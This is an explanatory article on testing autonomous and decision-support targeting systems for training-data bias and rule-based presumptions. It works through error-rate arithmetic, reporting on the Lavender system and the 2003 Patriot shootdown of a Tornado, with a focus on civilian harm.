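# Testing autonomous targeting systems for data bias and built-in rules

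## How an autonomous targeting system reaches a conclusion

An autonomous targeting system uses sensors and software to turn measurements of its surroundings into a conclusion about what a weapon may attack. In some systems the conclusion triggers a strike with no further human action, while in others it appears on a screen as a proposal for a person to accept or reject. Armed forces have used simple versions since the Second World War. Recent ones add machine learning, in which engineers train a model on examples instead of specifying what to look for.

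The software combines models trained on data with rules written by people. A model trained on thousands of labelled pictures of vehicles, for example, separates one kind of object from another by patterns that nobody wrote down. The rules specify which classes of object count as targets, where the weapon may search, and the minimum score the model must give. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers both under the term "artificial intelligence". An unbalanced set of pictures can distort a model, and a rule can rest on an assumption that fails in the field, so a tester has to know which part of the system produced a given conclusion.

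### Target profiles

Any weapon that finds its own targets needs a stored description of how a target appears to its sensors. Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy, analysed these descriptions, which it called target profiles, in a 2019 discussion paper. A target profile is the set of sensor readings or data patterns that a system treats as a sign of a target. It does not have to be digital. In a common type of anti-personnel mine, it is a spring that gives way under more than 10 kilograms, and in an anti-vehicle mine the threshold is closer to 150 kilograms.

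The profile never exactly matches the things its designers want to hit. A profile that covers anything heavier than 10 kilograms, for example, includes children and goats as well as soldiers. As Article 36 points out, a very narrow profile will miss real targets whose readings fall slightly outside it, while a crude one includes objects nobody meant to attack. A commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles with a weapon that homes in on engine heat has to know that civilian cars also have warm engines.

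Fixed profiles are decades older than machine learning. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, the former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work (2021) gives "Fido" as the first American example, dating it to May 1943. Fido was an air-dropped torpedo that steered towards the noise of German submarines. By the 1980s, the Patriot and Aegis air defences had automatic modes for raids too large for their operators to handle. CAPTOR, a moored mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected a sound that matched a submarine's. Work rates its risk of a wrong strike as extremely low because there was nothing civilian in the deep water and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

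Autonomous weapons have a less reassuring record on land. LOCAAS, an American weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War, could search 62 square miles for missile launchers that matched a stored library. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders declined to field it because they thought the risk of unintended strikes was too high, especially over larger areas and longer flights. Much of the older weapons' safety came from their use in empty places, so a truck on a public road is a harder case. The International Committee of the Red Cross reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, that armed forces still typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians.

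### One truck, from sensor to strike

Suppose a loitering munition is circling above a country road when a flatbed truck comes into view. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that stays over an area until it finds a target to dive into. This munition and its numbers are imaginary, but the steps are typical of what soldiers call the detect-to-engage sequence, or kill chain.

The system begins with data from its sensors. One camera records visible light and another records heat, and from the munition's height a truck may cover forty pixels by fifteen. People chose the lenses, the wavelengths, and the height and angle of flight, and those choices limit the information available to every later step. If a rack of rocket tubes and a load of drainpipes produce the same pattern of pixels, no later step can tell them apart.

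Detection means finding the parts of an image that contain an object. A neural network scans each frame and returns boxes, each with a score. The network learns in training which edges, textures and warm spots raise the score. An engineer sets a cut-off, say 0.3, and the software discards any box that scores below it. If a motorcyclist beside the truck scores only 0.2, the record will omit that person, and so will any later estimate of harm to bystanders.

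The next step is classification. A model takes the part of the image inside the box around the truck and gives each class on a list a score, such as 0.91 for "military truck", 0.07 for "civilian truck" and 0.02 for "bus". The model learns how to turn pixels into scores during training, but people choose the classes and label the training images. In this common design the scores always add up to 1, so a fire engine, which is not on the list, will still receive some score for "military truck". A score of 0.91 can be read as a probability only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that conclusions given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

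A warship is a military objective by its nature, but a civilian truck becomes one only through its use or intended use. The ICRC argues that use and purpose depend on contextual cues, which generalised target profiles are poorly suited to capture. A farmer may drive an old army truck, and a bakery van may carry mortar shells. Better images do not solve this problem, because a model trained on appearance can at best classify vehicles by how they look.

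Tracking joins the detections in successive frames into one moving object. Most of this uses formulas written by programmers. A formula predicts where a truck should be in the next frame, and the software accepts a new detection as the same truck if it is close enough to the prediction. Some trackers also compare appearance with a learned model. Another written formula combines scores over time. Ten frames taken within a second are nearly the same picture, so a formula that counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will turn one mistake into near certainty. A written rule also determines whether a vehicle keeps its label after it has been hidden from view. If a truck labeled "military" passes under trees for four seconds and a different truck comes out, the second truck may inherit the label.

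The track then reaches the rule layer, a list of conditions that people wrote in advance. The class must be on the approved list, the average score must exceed 0.85, the truck must be inside the search area, the authorised time must not have run out, and no friendly unit may have reported that position. Some rules are presumptions, which assign a conclusion by default and keep it until contrary evidence arrives. A designer might treat any vehicle on this road after curfew as hostile. Treating an unclear object as civilian is also a presumption, and is closer to the legal rule for cases of doubt. Written rules can also depend on data. An engineer typed in the 0.85 threshold but probably chose it by looking at the model's results on a set of test pictures, so any fault in those pictures would have carried over into the rule.

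The last step is engagement. If every condition is met, guidance software steers the munition onto the tracked target and a fuze sets off the warhead. People set the limits on this step in advance, such as the last moment at which the munition can break off, and decide whether it must wait for someone to approve the dive.

### Who selects the target

That last choice separates the types of system. The standard American definitions are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. The text may soon change because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year.

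The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further action from its operator. The munition belongs in this class if it picks out the truck and dives, even if an operator watches and can call off the dive. The directive calls a weapon with this kind of supervision an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may detect, identify, track and prioritise targets by itself, so the whole chain above can run inside it as long as a person chooses the target. A specific target group has to be a discrete set, such as one particular formation of tanks, not a general class. An operator who launches the munition against "military trucks on this road" has therefore not selected a target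 in the directive's sense, and the weapon is autonomous.

The definition depends on how people intend to use a weapon as well as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target, which makes the Altius semi-autonomous in practice. The article also describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive leaves open whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

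A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person who decides whether to attack. The truck's picture might go from a surveillance drone to a server at headquarters, where the same detector and classifier process it and the truck becomes the fourth entry on a list of proposed targets. The ICRC excludes such tools from its definition of autonomous weapons. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and the Department of Defense's testing guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, disputes this boundary and argues that software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets is itself a weapon system. The argument is strong on technical grounds, because a classifier that mistakes a farm truck for an army truck makes the same mistake on a server as in a munition. But a person decides whether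 to act on the server's output, and the value of that safeguard depends on how often the person catches the mistake.

### Counting the errors

When a system sorts objects into targets and non-targets, it can mark a real target, miss a real target, mark a non-target (a false alarm), or correctly leave a non-target unmarked. Suppose 10,000 vehicles use the road in a month, 100 of them are lawful targets, and the system judges all 10,000.

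| | Marked as target | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Non-targets | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the system marks, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it marks, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of marked objects that are real targets, here 90 out of 288, or only about 31%. For a munition that dives on the first vehicle it marks, precision is the chance of hitting a real target.

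The gap comes from prevalence, the share of targets among all the objects the system meets. Write S for sensitivity, F for the false alarm rate and P for prevalence. Out of N vehicles, N × P are targets and the system marks S × N × P of them. It also marks F × N × (1 − P) of the rest. Dividing the correct marks by all marks, N cancels:

Precision = (S × P) / (S × P + F × (1 − P))

With a sensitivity (S) of 0.90, a false alarm rate (F) of 0.02 and a prevalence (P) of 0.01, precision is 0.009 / 0.0288, or 31%. On a test range where half the vehicles are targets, the same sensitivity and false alarm rate give a precision of 98%. A commander can therefore learn very little about precision on the road from a test report that gives precision without prevalence. To reach 90% precision on the road at the same sensitivity, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.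 They could raise the cut-off in the rule layer, but the system would then also miss more real targets.

### Legal duties and the vocabulary of testing

The law partly determines how many errors are tolerable. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three main duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, including every feasible step to verify the target and minimize incidental harm.

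The ICRC holds that people must make these judgements and cannot hand them to a machine. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which truck it will strike, or when, so the commander must assess in advance every strike it might carry out in the area and period of its use. To do this, the commander has to rely largely on testers' earlier findings.

Their work consists of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which military documents often abbreviate as TEVV. Testing means operating a system, or part of it, under known conditions and recording what happens. Evaluation means judging what the records imply for the intended use. Verification means checking that the system meets its written specification, and validation means checking that both the system and the specification suit the real task and setting. If the specification for the truck classifier requires 90% sensitivity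 and a 2% false alarm rate on 5,000 stored pictures, a tester can verify it in an afternoon. Validation takes longer because someone has to find out whether the pictures resemble this road in this season, and whether "military truck" was the right thing to look for. Verification can also mean little, because a system can fully meet a poor specification. The testing guidebook lists requirements for autonomous behaviour that are "incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined" among the common difficulties.

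The developer, usually a contractor, tests the system first, on its own data and premises. In developmental testing, which follows and overlaps with the developer's work, government engineers measure performance under controlled conditions while the design can still change. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. Directive 3000.09 requires both kinds of government testing and calls for operational testing against an adversary who adapts. For the truck, the developer would count errors on stored pictures, and the government engineers would fly the munition over vehicles parked at measured distances. The operational testers would give the truck to a crew with camouflage netting and an incentive to hide it.

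## How bias enters through training data

The truck classifier described above learned from pictures that people chose and labelled, so its mistakes depend on those choices. People call a systematic fault of this kind "bias", but they use the word in three ways and often misunderstand each other.

Statisticians use "bias" to mean an error that keeps going in the same direction. If every training picture of a military truck was taken in summer, the model's mistakes in winter will follow a pattern, and another thousand summer pictures will not remove it. Diplomats usually mean an unfair difference between social groups, as when a system recognises light-skinned civilians more often than dark-skinned ones. Bias can also mean a deliberate weighting by designers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian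 Law* (2025) gives the example of an autonomous weapon deliberately biased towards one type of enemy tank because it is programmed to attack that type.

Training-data bias is a systematic statistical gap between the examples and labels a model learned from and the situations in which people use it. It can arise without anyone intending it, and it may or may not affect one social group more than others.

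### What SIPRI counts as bias

*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), an earlier SIPRI paper, found no agreed definition of bias among experts or governments. It suggested using the word for performance that differs unjustifiably with social characteristics such as race, gender and class. SIPRI's 2025 report adds a condition about intent, defining a biased system as one "unintentionally inclined towards or against certain individuals or groups of people" in a systemic and unfair way.

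If a model confuses civilian fuel tankers with missile carriers because its training set contained few tankers seen from above, the fault is not bias by either definition, because no social group is involved. A wrong strike on the tanker would still kill its driver. SIPRI's own material uses the term more broadly than the definition allows. The 2025 report lists misidentified civilian objects among the harms of bias, and Blanchard and Bruun describe a threat-detection tool that was trained on rural data and fails in cities. Arguing that the tanker error becomes bias if most tanker drivers belong to one community would make the label depend on who drives, even though the fault's cause and remedy would be the same.

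SIPRI chose the narrow meaning because it is the one governments have raised. That choice suits a diplomatic debate, but a tester who used the narrow meaning as a checklist would miss the tanker. The word "unintentionally" also excludes cases where an engineer knowingly treats being male as a sign of being a fighter.

SIPRI's account, which is more useful to a tester, identifies three sources of bias. Some bias exists in society before a system is built. If news photographs online show more dark-skinned terrorists than white ones, a model that learns from them may be quicker to mark black people as threats. More bias enters during data processing and algorithm development, when developers decide how to label examples, what to measure and what to reward in training. The rest arises in use, when a system operates in places or among people its designers did not foresee, or when a model that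 keeps learning picks up the habits of a particular operator.

These categories show where a fault originated. To repair it, an engineer also has to know how it got into the model, because the same wrong label can come from an old prejudice or from a hurried annotator.

### Samples and labels

Bias enters most simply when the training data do not match the place where the system is used. SIPRI gives the example of a system that was trained without pictures of people in wheelchairs, so it fails to detect them and leaves them out of its estimate of civilian harm.

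An overall score can hide poor performance on a small group. Suppose testers run a people detector on 1,000 pictures, 950 of people on foot and 50 of people in wheelchairs. The detector finds 98% of the people on foot but only 40% of the wheelchair users. It has found 951 of the 1,000 people, so the testers report a detection rate of 95%.

Collecting more pictures of the missing group helps, but Bruun and Bo, two SIPRI researchers, pointed out on the ICRC's law and policy blog in 2025 that data which closely fit a local population require more surveillance of that population.

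A representative sample can still carry wrong labels. If annotators mislabel one picture in twenty at random, the errors are spread across all kinds of truck, and a large training set mostly averages them out. But if they label every green truck as military, the model learns to classify green forestry trucks as targets, and more pictures labeled the same way reinforce the error.

A label can also cover more than its name suggests. Human Rights Watch (2024) notes that the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups". If a targeting model learned from definitions that broad, it would flag people who resemble either human rights workers or fighters. Human Rights Watch raises this as a possibility and does not claim to know which definitions the military used.

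Labels applied too broadly are hard to detect because the test data usually contain the same errors. If annotators label 1,000 trucks as military but 200 of them belong to the forestry service, a model that marks exactly those 1,000 trucks gets a precision of 100% in the test, although its real precision is 80%.

### Proxies for status

Fighters without uniforms pose a different problem, because no sensor can measure membership of an armed group. Designers have to use a proxy, something measurable that tends to go with membership. Bruun and Bo describe a system whose designers treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers may also use them heavily. Their other example of a proxy is a group of armed men, who may be hunting or celebrating.

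Even a proxy that is more common among fighters than civilians can be weak evidence that a person is a fighter. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 100 are fighters, and 80% of the fighters and 20% of the civilians carry prepaid cards. That makes 80 fighters and 1,980 civilians with cards, so the probability that a cardholder is a fighter is 80 in 2,060, or about 4%. If war raises civilian use to 80% as well, the probability falls to 1%, the share of fighters in the whole town, and carrying a card is no longer evidence that someone is a fighter.

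Systems usually combine many proxies, which works well if they are independent. Three independent proxies, each four times as common among fighters as among civilians, would raise the probability that a person in this town is a fighter from 1% to about 39%. But a family whose house has been bombed may change its address, phones and daily movements in the same week. If the three proxies always appear together, they provide no more evidence than one, and the true probability is still about 4%.

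Removing sensitive information, such as ethnicity or gender, from training data does not reliably prevent bias. Blanchard and Bruun explain that models can still reproduce stereotypes because they are good at finding patterns that developers are unlikely to notice. For example, a person's district, dialect and phone contacts may together indicate the missing information.

### Shortcut features

People choose proxies, but a model can also find a misleading clue by itself. A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data without being part of what makes the label true. In pictures from above, the obvious candidate is the ground. Suppose the army photographed most of its own trucks at a training area and most civilian trucks in a town:

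| | On dirt | On asphalt |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks | 900 | 100 |
| Civilian trucks | 100 | 900 |

A model that ignored the trucks and labeled pictures "military" whenever they showed dirt would be right 90% of the time. If the testers drew their pictures from the same collection as the training data, it would also score 90% on the test. On a dirt road, it would mark every vehicle as military, so if 100 of 10,000 vehicles there were targets, its precision would be 1%.

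Real models tend to mix good clues with bad ones, which makes the fault harder to notice. For example, a truck's shape might be five times as likely for a civilian vehicle as for a military one, but the truck is on dirt, which was nine times as common under military trucks in the training pictures. Starting from even odds, a model that multiplies the two clues gets odds of 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8 to 1, that the truck is military, a probability of 64%. If every truck on that road drives on dirt, the ground should not affect the result, and the shape alone would give odds of 1 to 5, or about 17%.

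The standard historical example is MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of mostly Soviet-designed vehicles, which the US military sponsored in the 1990s. Its makers recorded each type of vehicle on much the same patch of ground in both the training and the test images. Researchers later blanked out the vehicles and found that classifiers could still identify the type from the remaining ground far more often than chance. A high score on MSTAR is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises vehicles. More varied ground would weaken this clue, but classifiers can rely on the season, the type of sensor or the cropping of the images in the same way.

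### Lavender

Much of the public evidence about labels in a real targeting system concerns Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza from October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of such tools. The system scored people but did not attack them, so it was a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon.

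According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set a threshold, and people who scored above it became potential targets. At its peak, the list of potential targets had about 37,000 names.

One source who worked with the team that trained the system told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom the source did not regard as militants. Civil defence workers' calls follow a pattern that suits rescue work. The source argued that once the model had learned to treat this pattern as a sign of an operative, it was more likely to pick out other civilians with similar habits,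 even if their records were not in the training data.

The training method may also have introduced an error. Human Rights Watch examined a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The organisation concluded that the tool in the presentation, which it believes was Lavender or a closely related tool, used positive-unlabelled learning. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes Lavender in the same way. The developers have a few confirmed cases and a very large number of people about whom they know nothing, and the model learns what separates the confirmed cases from everyone else.

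For people with any given profile, a simple relation holds, provided that every name on the list is correct:

Share on the list = (share of fighters already known) × (share who are fighters)

Suppose the army knows 25% of all fighters, and 20% of the people who make many calls are on its list of known fighters. Dividing 20% by 25% suggests that 80% of frequent callers are fighters. This estimate is valid only if the army is as likely to know a fighter who calls often as any other fighter. If the army finds fighters by listening to phones, it might know 50% of those who call often, and the true share would then be 40%. Outsiders do not know whether Lavender's developers made this calculation or how they chose their confirmed cases.

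The best-known number about Lavender is an error rate of about 10%. Sources told Abraham that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found the system 90% accurate at identifying an affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved its use on a large scale. Because the sample included only people the system had marked, the 90% figure measures precision and can't show how many militants Lavender missed.

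A 10% error rate across 37,000 names means 3,700 people wrongly marked. With a sample of 300, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, so the number could be anywhere from roughly 2,400 to 5,000. The false alarm rate would still look excellent, because 3,700 people is less than 0.2% of Gaza's population of about 2.3 million.

There are two reasons to think the real error was larger. First, the check reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran ministries and a police force, while the legal question is whether someone belongs to its armed wing or takes a direct part in the fighting. A police officer could count as a correct answer in the sample and still be a civilian. Second, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the system at times returned civil defence staff and police officers.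 People just below the old threshold look less like the known militants, so the error rate among them should be higher than in the original sample.

Some reported mistakes had little to do with the model, and better training labels would not have prevented them. B. said that most errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The score may have been right about the phone's former user, but the system attached it to the wrong person.

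For alleged junior militants, the sources said, the only required check was that the target was a man. The reasoning was that the armed wings had no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and could usually tell the target's sex from the voice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 marked people are civilians and 20 of those civilians are women. The check removes the women and leaves 80 civilians among 980 names, so precision rises from 90% to just under 92%. The check cannot identify male civilians marked by mistake, such as a policeman, a rescue worker or a brother with a borrowed phone.

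The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. A spokesperson told +972 and Local Call that there was no kill list and that the army did not use AI to incriminate people. In a longer reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. They described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF said that their directives require analysts to examine each target independently and that their procedures require an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm.

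The IDF's denial that such a predictive system exists is hard to reconcile with what one of its commanders said earlier. In footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, a Unit 8200 commander described a machine that finds dangerous people by their similarity to people on lists of known militants. He said the army first used it in its May 2021 operation in Gaza. He also said that people make the final decisions, which is consistent with the IDF's reply.

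The evidence on what happened after October 2023 is weaker. For the labels, the 90% figure and the male check, the public has only anonymous testimony and a conflicting description of official procedure. Both could be partly true, since officers do not always follow directives. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) covers a film that draws on a larger group of witnesses, 24 anonymous Israeli insiders. But Abraham co-directed the film, so it is not a fully independent check on his earlier reporting. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argued nine months into the war that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The account of the labels is credible because its source worked with the training team and because it explains the errors that other officers described, but it comes from only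 one person.

### Past strikes as training data

Lavender's developers reportedly started from lists of known members. Another possible source of labels is the record of earlier attacks, since an army that has fought for years has thousands of examples on file. But a strike record shows only that somebody decided to attack a person, who may not have been a fighter. If one strike in ten was a mistake and nobody corrected the files, those mistakes enter the training set as correct answers. A model tested against the same files then scores higher for repeating them.

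Accurate records can also introduce bias. Blanchard and Bruun describe a data set that correctly shows where an army has attacked terrorist cells, in a region where some places were watched much more heavily than others. Suppose two districts, East and West, each have 10,000 men, of whom 100 are fighters. Drones spend 80% of their hours over East and find 80 fighters there and 20 in West. A model trained on this record will rate a man from East as four times as suspicious as a man from West, although both districts have the same share of fighters. If commanders then divide drone hours in proportion to these scores each year, East will keep getting 80% of them, and each new record will again show 80 fighters in East and 20 in West, which will appear to confirm the model.

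Some commentators think this has already happened with signature strikes, which target people for their pattern of behaviour without confirming who they are. The United States carried out such strikes in Pakistan and Yemen. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, the strikes sometimes targeted men because they were of military age and lived in a particular town. The article cites a 2015 finding by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, that signature strikes confused civilian with combatant conduct in certain cultures. It states that this confusion "has been encoded into targeting AI".

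The article offers no evidence for that last step. It names no model or programme trained on data from signature strikes, nor any such data set, and elsewhere it makes the weaker claim that AI trained on those campaigns "could repeat these excesses". Blanchard and Bruun also present their example of skewed strike records as hypothetical.

Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, reportedly selected people by pattern and used sex as a test of status, as American targeting had. Its reported training data were lists of Palestinian operatives and ministry employees, with no mention of American strike records or earlier Israeli strikes. The similarity in method is sometimes taken as proof that Lavender's bias came from strike records, but the two armies could have made the same mistake independently.

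Whether a new model inherits the targeting policy of an old campaign depends mostly on the labels in its training data. A detector trained on drone footage of Yemen with labels such as "truck" and "person" may have trouble with other landscapes, but it has learned nothing about who should be attacked. If the same footage labelled everyone hit by a missile as a "militant", a model trained on it would also learn the targeting policy. To show that this has happened, someone would have to produce the training records or a credible witness to how the developers made them, as Abraham did for the civil defence workers.

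## Rules that work as presumptions

People can also put a mistake into a targeting system directly, by writing it as a rule. In March 2003 an American air defence battery shot down a British jet over Kuwait after the battery's computer classified the jet as a missile, partly because the jet had not answered a radio challenge. A rule that bases a conclusion on the lack of a reply is a presumption.

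### The form of a presumption

A presumption has the form "if A, and B has not been shown, conclude C". Under the curfew rule in the truck example, if a vehicle is on the road after curfew (A) and nobody has shown that it is civilian (B), the system treats it as hostile (C). That conclusion no longer holds if a patrol reports that the vehicle is an ambulance.

In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels a valid conclusion. Presumptions belong to non-monotonic logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Monotonic Logic* (2001) describes as a way to capture conclusions that people draw tentatively and may take back. The computer scientist Antoniou writes the presumption of innocence as a rule of this kind: if someone is accused, and nothing known contradicts their innocence, conclude that they are innocent. A computer that applies this rule checks only the information it already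 has, not whether anyone has looked for contrary evidence or whether the radio that would deliver that evidence is working.

A related shortcut from database theory, the closed-world assumption, treats a statement as false if it does not follow from the records. The munition's rule layer relied on this assumption when it checked that no friendly unit had reported the truck's position. The lack of a report can mean that no friendly unit is there, or that one is there but its radio has failed.

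Presumptions also shift the burden of proof, as Godden and Walton's *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation* (2007) explains. In a courtroom, the side with the burden knows about it and can call witnesses, but a driver on the curfew road does not know that a munition overhead treats the truck as hostile by default, and has no way to rebut that.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 1983 that presumptions guide action when a decision cannot wait for the facts. Anyone who proposes a presumption has to justify having a default at all, and then justify choosing this default over its opposite. That choice can rest on probability or on values. For example, courts presume innocence because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, regardless of how many defendants are guilty.

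It is easy to confuse a presumption with other parts of a targeting system. They differ most clearly when information is missing:

| Part of the system | Example | When information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | Treat a vehicle out after curfew as hostile unless someone shows that it is civilian | The default conclusion stands |
| Hard prohibition | Never fire outside the search area | The ban stands, and no evidence about the target can lift it |
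| Score threshold | Mark a truck if its score exceeds 0.85 | Without a score, the rule gives no answer |
| Statistical prior | One vehicle in 100 on this road is a target | The estimate stays at 1% |
| Learned pattern | A model gives higher scores at night because most of its night pictures showed military trucks | The model scores whatever input it gets |

Applying the presumption leads straight to a full conclusion, whereas a prior of 1% is an estimate that evidence raises or lowers by degrees and that does not require anyone to act. A learned pattern can have the same effect as a presumption, but an engineer cannot find it in a list of rules and delete it.

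Real systems mix these parts. A threshold may set how much evidence is enough to show B. If a camera fails and the classifier gives no score, the designer must have decided in advance what the system does next, usually by writing a presumption.

### Three hidden premises

A presumption is reliable only if the default is right in most of the cases that trigger it. When the default is wrong, contrary evidence must also exist and reach the system before it acts.

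The curfew rule assumes that most vehicles out at night are hostile, that civilians with a good reason to drive carry a permit, and that news of the permit reaches the munition before it dives. If farmers start to move their crops at night to avoid air raids, it is no longer usually right to presume that a vehicle is hostile. A man who rushes his wife to hospital has no permit to clear him. If the police issue him one while their radio link is down, the munition never receives the news.

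The three premises fit into one formula. Let P be the share of hostile vehicles among those that trigger the rule, E the chance that evidence exists to clear a civilian one, and D the chance that existing evidence arrives in time. The system then clears a civilian vehicle with probability E × D. If no hostile vehicle can produce such evidence,

Share of uncleared vehicles that are hostile = P / (P + (1 − P) × (1 − E × D))

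This is the formula for precision from the first section, with a sensitivity of 1 and a false alarm rate of 1 − E × D. If half the vehicles out at night are hostile and E and D are both 90%, the presumption is right 84% of the time. With no change to the rule's text, the presumption is right 65% of the time if a bad radio link cuts D to 50%, and 5% of the time if the link is good but only 1% of the vehicles are hostile.

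### No reply, so hostile

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the aircraft may be hostile, its transponder may be broken, or the air-defense battery may not have loaded the right codes.

Suppose that hostile aircraft never reply, that 1% of friendly replies fail, and that a radar sees 1,000 friendly aircraft for each hostile one. Of the 1,000 friendly aircraft, 990 reply and 10 stay silent. The hostile aircraft is also silent, which makes 11 silent aircraft. A rule that treats every silent aircraft as hostile is therefore right 1 time in 11, or about 9% of the time, even though 99% of friendly replies succeed.

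In a battle with equal numbers of friendly and hostile aircraft, the same rule and equipment would be right 99% of the time. For the rule to be right 90% of the time with 1,000 friendly aircraft for each hostile one, replies could fail only about once in 9,000 challenges.

Challenging an aircraft a second time helps only if the second failure to reply is independent of the first. Two independent challenges would leave one silent friendly aircraft for every ten hostile ones, and the rule would be right 91% of the time. But a transponder without power won't reply to any challenge. If every failure is of that kind, the rule would still be right only 9% of the time.

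A defender of the rule can answer that 9% may be enough if the threat is severe. With ten wrong shots for each right one, firing saves lives on balance only if the hostile aircraft would have killed more than ten times as many people as a wrong shot does. If a wrong shot kills two people in a jet, the hostile aircraft would have to kill more than 20. An incoming nuclear warhead would easily exceed that number, but a single missile aimed at a radar might not. The comparison also leaves out the option of waiting for more information.

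### The Tornado

The Patriot is an American system that uses radar and guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and missiles. Its task in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

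The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the first shootdown. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair. It had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. An IFF challenge got no response, and the track met all the classification criteria, so the crew fired. The missile killed the pilot and the navigator. The Patriot's computer had reached the wrong conclusion, but people made the final decision, so the system did not act as an autonomous weapon here.

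The computer's criteria covered flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. They were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Invented numbers show how much this matters. The IFF example had 10 silent friendly aircraft and one hostile object, which we assume here is a missile that fits any version of the criteria. If broad criteria also fit 20% of the friendly aircraft, they produce two false alarms for each true one, so 33% of alarms are correct. If tight criteria fit only 1% of those aircraft, 91% of alarms are correct. Broad criteria would catch a missile that nobody knew Iraq had bought, but they produce more false alarms when more friendly aircraft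 are in the sky.

The friendly reply failed because of problems on both the jet and the battery. Coalition aircraft used two IFF codes, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this might explain the missing codes. It also judged that the crew would have been more likely to recognise the jet if they had had a wider view of the airspace.

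The absence of a warning also served as a presumption that the Tornado's IFF was working. Ground crew had checked its Mode 4 before the engines started, and it worked. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the jet answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure of a kind that the cockpit might not display. The crew could follow the procedures for a failed IFF only if they knew it had failed.

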